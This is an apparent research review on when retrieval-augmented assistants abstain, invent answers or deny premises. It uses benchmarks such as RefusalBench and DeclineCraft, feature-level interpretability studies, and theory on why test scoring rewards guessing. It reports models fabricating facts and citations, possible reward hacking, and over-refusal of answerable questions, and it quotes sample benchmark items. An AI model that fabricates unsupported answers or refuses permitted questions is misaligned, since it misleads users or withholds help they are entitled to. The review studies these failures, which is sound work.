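| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Google's product had the highest accuracy but the second-highest score, partly because every ungrounded answer counted as wrong, even if it was true. If we count the true ones as correct, Google's score rises to about 0.85 and OpenAI's to 0.87, so OpenAI's product still leads but the gap nearly closes. The order of the Google and CustomGPT.ai products depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, CustomGPT.ai's product overtakes Google's because it often declines to answer, which avoids the larger penalty.

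### Refusing for the right reason

These two tests covered one model and three products. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on documents with many kinds of flaw. They started with questions that strong models could answer, then had four language models alter the question or the documents using one of 176 methods. A method might remove the needed fact, add a contradiction, make a name ambiguous or build a false assumption into the question. The researchers kept an altered version only if all four models approved it. A human expert checked a sample of the approved versions and accepted about nine in ten.

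Some changes were mild enough that a careful reader could still answer the question, while the rest made it unanswerable. One test used a single document per question. The other used ten passages, at least half of them irrelevant, which is closer to what a real search returns.

The best model correctly refused 73.0% of the unanswerable questions in the single-document test, and the best in the multi-document test correctly refused 47.4%. These scores understate how often models refused, because a model also had to choose the right reason from a list, such as "missing information" or "contradictory context", and a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. On the multi-document test, GPT-4o refused 92.6% of the time but had a refusal accuracy of only 39.9%.

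A customer cares more about whether the assistant refuses at all, and models differed widely on this. Amazon's Nova-Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable multi-document questions. GPT-4o answered very few of them, but it also refused most of the answerable questions, attempting only 49 to Nova-Premier's 357. The single-document test showed the same kind of trade-off.

| Model | Answered unanswerable questions | Refused answerable questions |
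|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 63% |
| Claude models | about 11% | 32–42% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 18% |

The results in the right-hand column are worse than they would be in ordinary use because the answerable questions contained a mild flaw meant to prompt refusals. Still, the models that answered the fewest unanswerable questions generally refused more of the answerable ones. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before replying changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

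Only one of the six types of flaw in this test matches the shop's mattress question. In that type, the needed fact is absent, and it was the easiest of the six. On single documents, the leading models refused such questions for the right reason between 76% and 98% of the time. They also chose "missing information" for many questions with other flaws, so some of these correct refusals may reflect a default choice rather than careful reading.

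GPT-4o scored 98%, the top of that range, although it had abstained on only 61% of the policy questions under the strict prompt. The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Muhamed and colleagues gave the model a list of reasons for refusing, with an example of each, so it was clear that refusal was an expected reply. They also gave it one passage, whereas Foo and colleagues gave it five closely related answers to choose from. GPT-4o also refused most of the answerable questions, which makes a high score on the unanswerable ones easy to reach. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's rate of ungrounded answers in one system will hold in another.

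The operator also can't rely on asking the model how sure it is. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, at least 73% of replies gave the highest level, 90% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence matched its accuracy most closely, yet only 68.5% of its answers at that level were right. A shop that allowed answers at 80% confidence would have let nearly all of those mistakes through. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately.

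### From a test result to a customer's risk

All these rates apply to questions that the documents do not answer properly. How often an ordinary customer receives a false answer also depends on how common such questions are. If *u* is the share of questions that the documents don't cover, *a* the share of those that the assistant answers anyway, and *f* the share of those answers that are false, then the share of all customers who receive an invented answer to an uncovered question is

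u × a × f

Suppose one in ten of the shop's customers asks about something the help pages don't cover. The table shows what the measured rates would mean for 1,000 customers.

| Rates taken from | a | f | False answers per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai product | 17% | 33% | 6 |
| OpenAI product | 22% | 50% | 11 |
| GPT-4o, strict prompt | 39% | 67% | 26 |
| Google product | 98% | 38% | 37 |

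The products and GPT-4o were tested on different questions, so comparing their rows isn't a fair way to rank them. For GPT-4o, *f* also includes answers that were seriously incomplete. *f* would probably be higher for questions about a shop's unpublished rules than it was for the products.

None of the three studies measured *u*, although it matters as much as *a* and *f*. If only one in fifty customers asked an uncovered question, every figure in the last column would fall by four fifths. The shop can estimate *u* by reading a few hundred past conversations and checking which questions its pages answer. It can estimate *a* and *f* with a leave-one-out test on its own pages, but that test includes only questions that somebody thought worth answering on a help page. Questions nobody anticipated may be stranger and produce different mistakes.

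## Does retrieval make a model more or less willing to admit a gap?

Two studies seem to give opposite answers, mostly because they asked different kinds of questions. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that models abstained less often when they had documents to read. Their questions had answers, so fewer abstentions could mean that the documents had helped. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found that models abstained more than three times as often with documents as without them. They counted abstentions on questions that neither the documents nor the model's training could answer, where abstaining was the right response.

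### What makes a context sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The answer need not be true, so an outdated help page can be sufficient. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can use it.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient to answer the question. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page is on the right subject but insufficient. The shop's rules for coats and laptops are insufficient for the mattress question in the same way.

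Under this definition, context can be sufficient even when the query is ambiguous. If the question is which sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it covers both. By the same reasoning, the help pages are sufficient for "Can I return this after 30 days?" if the customer means either a coat or a laptop. The assistant would still have to ask which one, so a check for sufficient context can't replace a check for ambiguity.

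Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort a large number of cases. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

### Where the abstentions went

With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's hardly moved, from 34% to 31%. These are all 2024 models, several generations out of date. The size of these drops is uncertain because the paper doesn't name the dataset behind the figures, although Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix, which imply that it answered about half or more of the questions correctly in every dataset.

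The results for two smaller models are more informative because they show what the models did instead of abstaining. The models were given 500 questions from each of two datasets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Many of the questions require combining several facts. The prompts with documents and those without both invited the models to say "I don't know".

| Model and dataset | Documents | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
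|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | No | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% |
| | Yes | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | No | 18.8% | 57.0% | 24.2% |
| | Yes | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

With retrieved documents, Llama abstained less on HotpotQA, gave more correct answers and made slightly fewer mistakes, which is an improvement however heavily wrong answers are penalized. On MuSiQue, its correct answers rose by 16.8 points, but its wrong answers also rose by 6 points. Under the scoring rule for when to answer, that is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer, *k*, is below 2.8, so a shop with a penalty of 4 would have been better off without the documents.

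According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any context, and to 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The second percentage covers only questions with insufficient context, which may be harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase. But an increase this large suggests that passages on the right subject can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

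### Correct answers from insufficient context

Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of this, since the models could answer many of the questions without any documents. They also read the replies and found other explanations, including lucky guesses. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a fair chance when the question names two bands and asks which has more members.

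Sometimes the model combined a fact from the context with one it supplied itself. One question asks who originally voiced the character in the series that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. The passages describe the title as a video game and name Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In other cases the model guessed the intended reading of an ambiguous question, or the grader made a mistake.

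The rate also depends heavily on the questions. On the 115 cases that people had labelled, when the context was insufficient, the models answered only 8% to 23% correctly, abstained on 50% to 73% and got 15% to 40% wrong. An assistant that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose some correct answers, so Joren and colleagues propose combining the check for sufficient context with the model's own confidence.

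### Questions about the future

Thakur and colleagues needed questions whose answers were certain to be missing. They let the models search only a copy of the Minecraft Wiki, an encyclopedia of the video game, as it stood on 31 March 2025. A language model then wrote 300 questions from pages created after that date and 700 that the copy could answer. The researchers checked all 300 unanswerable questions by hand.

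To test whether the models had learned about the newer features in training, the researchers asked them the 300 questions without documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It must have been guessing from the game's older rules, and no model with an unknown training date did better. So some answers to the "unanswerable" questions were true, but the models had no good grounds for them.

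In one of these questions, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. The search returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

| Model | Reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with retrieval | The context does not contain the answer, and the model would need to know whether copper horse armor exists | Abstention |
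| Qwen3 32B with thinking, with retrieval | Copper horse armor is not a recognised item, so it provides 0 points; golden horse armor provides 7 | Premise denial |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval | Copper horse armor provides 8 points | Invented fact |

Gemma and Qwen3 both detected that the pages list no copper armor. Gemma treated this as a gap in the pages, while Qwen3 treated it as proof that the armor does not exist. That follows only if the pages are complete and up to date, which Qwen3 could not check. Qwen3 then used this conclusion to calculate a false number, and answered a question about gold that the player hadn't asked. Llama invented a number when it answered without the retrieved passages, but abstained when it received them.

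Thakur and colleagues count a premise denial as a failure even if it is true, because the model has no evidence for it. A player holding the copper armor will see that Qwen3 is wrong, but a program or a shop's customer relying on a model's answer may not notice such an error. If the shop's help pages predate a new product, an assistant that denies the product exists could send away a customer who wanted to buy it.

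Other tests define abstention differently. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* accept "pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as a form of abstention, so a reply that denies the premise could pass. The stricter distinction is also hard to apply when a reply says that the context lacks the answer and then denies that the item exists. A language model graded the DeclineCraft replies and matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 cases, but the annotators often disagreed with one another, mainly over these mixed replies.

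### How retrieval changed the replies

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking (writing out reasoning before the reply), for a total of 40 combinations. Each combination answered all 1,000 questions without documents, then with five passages from one search, and then with the option to request up to two more rounds of searching. The table gives the averages.

| | No retrieval | One search | Option to search again |
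|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable questions: abstained | 9.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 combinations and lowered it significantly in none. In the same experiment, it also made the same models abstain less on the answerable questions, as Joren and colleagues had found.

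The overall abstention rate depends on the mix of questions. If *u* is the share of questions that have no available answer, the rate is

without retrieval: 9.4(1 − u) + 17.1u

with one search: 2.7(1 − u) + 56.4u

The two are equal when *u* is about 15%. If only 5% of questions are unanswerable, overall abstention falls from 9.8% to 5.4% with retrieval, even though the models improve on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the models had become less willing to admit a gap.

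In DeclineCraft, passages on related subjects helped models recognise a gap, but in the results for Gemma they seemed to make gaps harder to recognise. The mix of questions doesn't fully explain this difference, and the prompts may account for part of it. Joren and colleagues' main prompt told models to use the search results and finish with "The answer is:", without mentioning that they could decline. Thakur and colleagues gave their models a sentence to use for refusing, both with and without documents.

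The prompt strongly affects how often models decline to answer. In a separate test, Thakur and colleagues used the instructions from RefusalBench, the earlier test that required models to answer only from the supplied text. With a single passage per question, nine combinations of model and thinking setting declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With DeclineCraft's own prompt, which also lets models use what they learned in training, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Many of the extra refusals followed the instructions correctly, because the search had supplied the right passage for 46% of the answerable questions.

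The models also differ between the two studies. Joren and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model, while DeclineCraft included the newer Gemma 3 27B, which abstained correctly on 71% of the unanswerable questions after one search. Nobody has run both sets of models on both prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the prompts. DeclineCraft also covers only one video game, and its 27 models are mostly open-weight or smaller commercial ones, with none of the strongest models of late 2026.

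### Why searching again can hurt

When models could search again, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations and rose significantly in none. Accuracy on the answerable questions improved by less than a point. If 100 of a system's 1,000 users asked something its documents don't cover, further searching at these rates would give the other 900 users the equivalent of about 7 more correct answers. It would also replace about 10 correct abstentions with unsupported answers or premise denials.

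One question is about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube. There are twelve, but the game's developers added the creature after the wiki copy was made. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B made up three archetypes. After one search, it correctly abstained. When allowed to search again, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed its three sizes. Each new search gave the model another chance to find something similar enough to use instead.

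Longer contexts may be part of the cause. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with the option to search again. In Foo and colleagues' policy test, GPT-4o also gave more wrong answers when it was given more material. The instructions for repeated searching could also have contributed, because they had the model judge whether the context was sufficient and what else to look for, but not whether to give up.

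Better search did not help either. Thakur and colleagues compared several search methods on 12 models. With plain keyword search, the models correctly abstained on 59.4% of the unanswerable questions. With the standard method, which combines keywords with embeddings, they abstained on 54.7%. Adding query rewriting and re-ranking lowered the rate to 49.8%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose slightly, from 70.1% to 71.4%. The abstention rate fell for all 12 models, but few of the individual differences were large enough to rule out chance. A more capable search probably returns passages that look more like an answer, even when there isn't one.

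The wording of the question has a similar effect. Each DeclineCraft question opens with a short scene, such as the ride across the plains, which leads the search toward familiar pages. Removing the scene raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, with an increase for all ten models tested. Customers often explain their situation before asking a question, so testing a shop's assistant on questions without that context may overstate how often it correctly abstains.

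### Larger, newer and thinking models

Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but they were not clearly better at abstaining. Across 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation with size was +0.60 for accuracy and −0.24 for correct abstention, and the second figure could easily be chance. After one search, the small Gemma 3 4B abstained correctly on 57% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, did so on 13%.

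Release date was not significantly related to correct abstention either. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that larger models and stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

The result for release date changes if we count premise denials as abstentions. Newer models then do better, with a correlation of +0.47. They seem to have become more likely to notice that something is missing, but often respond by denying that it exists. Counting denials also changes how some models compare. Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on an average of 35.1%, but with denials included, the figures are 72.0% and 73.9%.

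Without documents, thinking reduced correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models that could switch it on and off. The fall was significant for eight models, and none improved significantly. More than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became answers. If denials count as abstentions, the average fall disappears. Longer reasoning may therefore not make a model more likely to answer, but it seems to make it more likely to go from "I have not heard of this" to "this does not exist".

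With retrieval, turning on thinking had almost no effect on the average rate of correct abstention, because large gains in some models offset large losses in others. The rate rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount across the other seven. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 35% to 63%, while Gemma 4 31B's fell from 83% to 65%. An operator would have to test their chosen model with thinking on and off.

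None of the prompts warned that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, so Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would reduce premise denials. A shop could easily try one, for instance by stating that the help pages may not cover every current product.

### Models trained to abstain

Developers have also trained models specifically to abstain, and Thakur and colleagues tested three of them, all based on Qwen2.5 models, after one search. The two Trust-Align models learned to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 learned to say "I don't know" and explain what information is missing.

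| Model | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Attempted, answerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The Trust-Align models abstained on most of the unanswerable questions, but also on more than half of the answerable ones. They had not become much better at telling the two apart. Trust-Align 3B was 52.2% accurate on the questions it attempted, compared with 50.3% for the original model. This comparison is slightly unfair to Trust-Align 3B because DeclineCraft gives credit for answers from parametric knowledge, which Trust-Align's training discourages.

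Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy, but most of its gain in abstention came from its prompt. The same prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-3B's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%, and training added only another 12 points, bringing it to 87.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking switched off and no such training, matched that rate and attempted more of the answerable questions (78.7%).

### When irrelevant passages cause over-refusal

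Retrieval reduced abstention on DeclineCraft's answerable questions partly because the five search results included the needed passage for 91% of them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examined what happens when the search fails completely. The researchers asked a model simple factual questions many times without documents to find out which ones it could already answer. They then repeated the questions with ten irrelevant passages, or with nine irrelevant passages and one that supported the answer.

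Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions whose answers it had learned. It refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, and again refused none when given one supporting passage. An irrelevant passage might concern the same event as the question. A model that has learned when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended may refuse to give the date when given a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those Games.

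With ten irrelevant passages, the model refused questions it knew about as often as questions it didn't. The reported rates imply that it refused 54 of the 152 it knew (36%) and 55 of the 148 it didn't (37%). The passages made it refuse more often in general but didn't help it identify its own gaps. They also made its answers less accurate. Only 17% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 41% without passages.

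Refusing questions it could answer is a mistake for a general assistant, but the shop's assistant should answer only from the help pages, so it would be right to refuse questions the pages don't cover.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested two kinds of refusal training. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. The other method adds irrelevant passages to the training questions and teaches the model to answer if it already knows the answer and refuse if it doesn't. In the table, a good response is either a correct answer or a justified refusal.

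| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: refused known questions | Ten irrelevant passages: good responses | One supporting passage: refused known questions | One supporting passage: good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| With irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when every passage was irrelevant. Training with irrelevant passages reduced over-refusal and more than doubled the share of good responses, but the model learned to rely less on the passages it was given. Even when one of the ten passages supported the answer, it still refused 17.1% of the questions it could have answered without any documents.

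## Why does a model invent an answer instead of saying it is missing?

A customer asks the imaginary shop's assistant, "Can I return this mattress after 30 days?" The search fetches only the rules for coats and laptops, and the model makes up a return period for mattresses. Researchers usually call such an answer a *hallucination*, a word some use for false statements and others for anything the source text does not support. The search, the way the model generates text and its training can all contribute.

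### A passage on the right subject can look like evidence

The search always returns the nearest passages, so the model receives the coat and laptop rules in the same form as it would receive a mattress rule, usually with an instruction to answer from them.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) measured how much the resemblance matters. The model received one passage with each question. A relevant passage contained the answer or supported it, a distracting passage was close to the question in meaning but didn't help answer it, and a random passage came from the search results for a different question. The study also separated questions the model could answer without a passage from those it could not. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

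| Passage | Could answer alone: correct | Could answer alone: wrong | Could answer alone: abstained | Could not: correct | Could not: wrong | Could not: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

When the model did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one 1.9% of the time after reading a random passage and 25.1% of the time after reading a distracting one. The shop's coat and laptop rules are distracting passages for the mattress question. The left half of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The model still got 29.7% of them wrong after reading a distracting passage, so missing knowledge can't explain those mistakes.

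Yeh and Li also examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that changes at each layer as the model processes the prompt. In Llama 4, prompts with random passages formed a separate group by about layer 23. Prompts with relevant passages overlapped with those containing distracting passages until about layer 35, and the two groups never fully separated. This comparison relies heavily on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences, but it fits the table. The model easily detects a passage on the wrong subject, but has much more trouble with one on the right subject that lacks the answer.

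### Familiar names switch off a tendency to decline

If the passages don't supply an answer, the model can still write a likely one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but sentences like this usually end with a sport. In the same way, "You can return a mattress within" usually continues with a number of days.

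When they put the question in the usual chat format, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. Developers train chat models to decline to answer in such cases. To learn how this works inside the model, the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of it, made of *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked their findings by turning some features up or down in the real model.

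A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default in chats. Unfamiliar names strengthened these features, while a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features that suppressed them. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. When they turned those features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

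The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and reducing their activity enough made the model decline to answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

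They then asked the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made it decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature from its weights made it decline much less often. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Later stages of the model normally attend to a name to extract facts about it. The unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, which partly explains its effect on refusals.

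Neither study gave the model any documents, so applying the results to RAG is partly guesswork. But the mattress question resembles the Karpathy question. Mattresses and return periods are familiar, and only this shop's rule is missing, so a mechanism that responds to familiarity would probably not stop the answer.

The features also explain only part of the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually strong interventions, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A follow-up on the smallest Gemma 2 model, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that steering worked even where the model's knowledge was wrong, as in Arabic, where it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features therefore seem to track whether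 the model has an answer ready, whether or not that answer is correct.

A model may also have an internal signal that the answer is missing and answer anyway. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and of its own tendency to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that helped predict which of its answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73 (chance is 0.5) on questions the model answered rather than declined.

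### The balance between documents and memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies RAG by examining two kinds of component in a language model. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another, and some, called copying heads, specialise in reproducing earlier words. Feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training. The paper estimates how closely each response followed the passages that the heads attended to, and how much the feed-forward layers changed the model's choice of words.

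In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads scored higher for using the context in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers contributed more in the hallucinated responses. To test whether these differences cause hallucination, the researchers disturbed the heads that copy from the context and amplified those later layers. This hurt the model's ability to predict truthful responses more than doing the same to other heads and layers.

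They also tried the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the later feed-forward layers whenever a word looked likely to be hallucinated. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

However, the study covers only cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. It helps explain why an assistant might get the coat rule wrong even after retrieving the right help page. The mattress question has no correct rule to copy, and stronger copying could make the assistant more likely to apply the coat's 60 days. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. That fault leads to a mattress rule invented from the coat page, while relying too heavily on memory leads to one invented from what the model learned in training about other shops.

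The studies that changed the model's internals did not test the shop's problem, in which the documents lack the answer. Lindsey's and Ferrando's teams used no documents, and Sun's team used relevant ones. Yeh and Li tested passages that lacked the answer, but they only observed the model's internal state.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

A model's tendency to invent missing facts begins in pretraining, when the model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model trained this way will make false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true.

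Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones like those in the training text and half are drawn at random from all the possible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when writing then has a lower limit:

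error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. The proof takes three steps.

1. Every error that passes the cutoff has a probability above 1/|E|. If a tenth of all possible errors pass, the model must therefore produce them more than a tenth of the time.
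2. Some valid text falls below the cutoff. Because of calibration, about the same share of the model's own output must fall below it too, give or take δ. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest consists of errors.
3. Each kind of mistake counts for half the test, so adding the two shares gives twice the misclassification rate. This sum cannot exceed the model's error rate plus the two small terms.

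If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model cannot tell the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its misclassification rate is close to one half, so the formula gives an error rate close to 100% if the model names a date.

The researchers also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the training text repeats them many times. The shop's mattress rule is like an unseen birthday, except that a guess is more likely to be right because there are fewer plausible return periods than dates.

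A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text poorly, so its δ would be large. Pretraining reduces δ. Kalai and colleagues conclude that training a model to match text naturally leads to errors, even when the text includes many examples of people admitting ignorance.

### Why guessing survives later training

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, an abstention or a clarifying question. This is the case *k* = 0 in the scoring rule for when to answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

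Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a reasonable answer that contains invented facts. Letting the model search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search fails.

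*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained much more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini, the model that guessed more.

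To reduce errors, the researchers then had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, and all four scored worse by the standard measure.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused today's models to guess. A model might also guess because it cannot detect that it lacks the fact. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally.

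Naboulsi tried to determine whether models invent citations only because they lack knowledge or also because training rewarded invention. The test used 900 questions about law, science and medicine that called for sources. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. A model is unlikely to have learned an obscure source and cannot have learned one that does not exist, so if missing knowledge were the only cause, it should invent citations about equally often for the last two groups. If training had rewarded invention, Naboulsi expected invented citations to increase after training mainly on the questions where invention was most likely to be rewarded.

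Training after pretraining raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase did not follow the predicted pattern. The further-trained models also invented far more citations when explicitly asked for them, while the three pretrained models invented fewer. Naboulsi concludes that a reward for looking well sourced may be responsible, but that the models may simply have learned to follow instructions. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training. The further-trained models also cited more sources overall, which gave them more chances to invent one.

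Later training can also have the opposite effect. When Yeh and Li gave the pretrained version of Gemma a distracting passage and a question it could not answer on its own, it abstained 12.8% of the time and was wrong 72.4% of the time. After instruction training, it abstained 74.2% of the time and was wrong 25.1% of the time. Much of the contrast with Naboulsi's results may come from the different requests, since a request for a source calls for a specific item, while an unhelpful passage gives the model a reason to decline. This explanation is uncertain because the models also differed.

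Besides tests, human ratings may also encourage models to invent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models learn this preference. A model could then earn a higher reward for inventing a mattress rule than for admitting that the rule is missing, much as a guess can score higher than a clarifying question when raters judge single replies.

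Developers still seem to have considerable freedom over how often their models guess. The AA-Omniscience test reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future (2026), that rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right. Its two figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate is presumably the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. That would mean GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. All three companies compete on much the same leaderboards, so the usual scoring cannot fully determine how often a model guesses.

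### Does the theory explain errors when the documents are silent?

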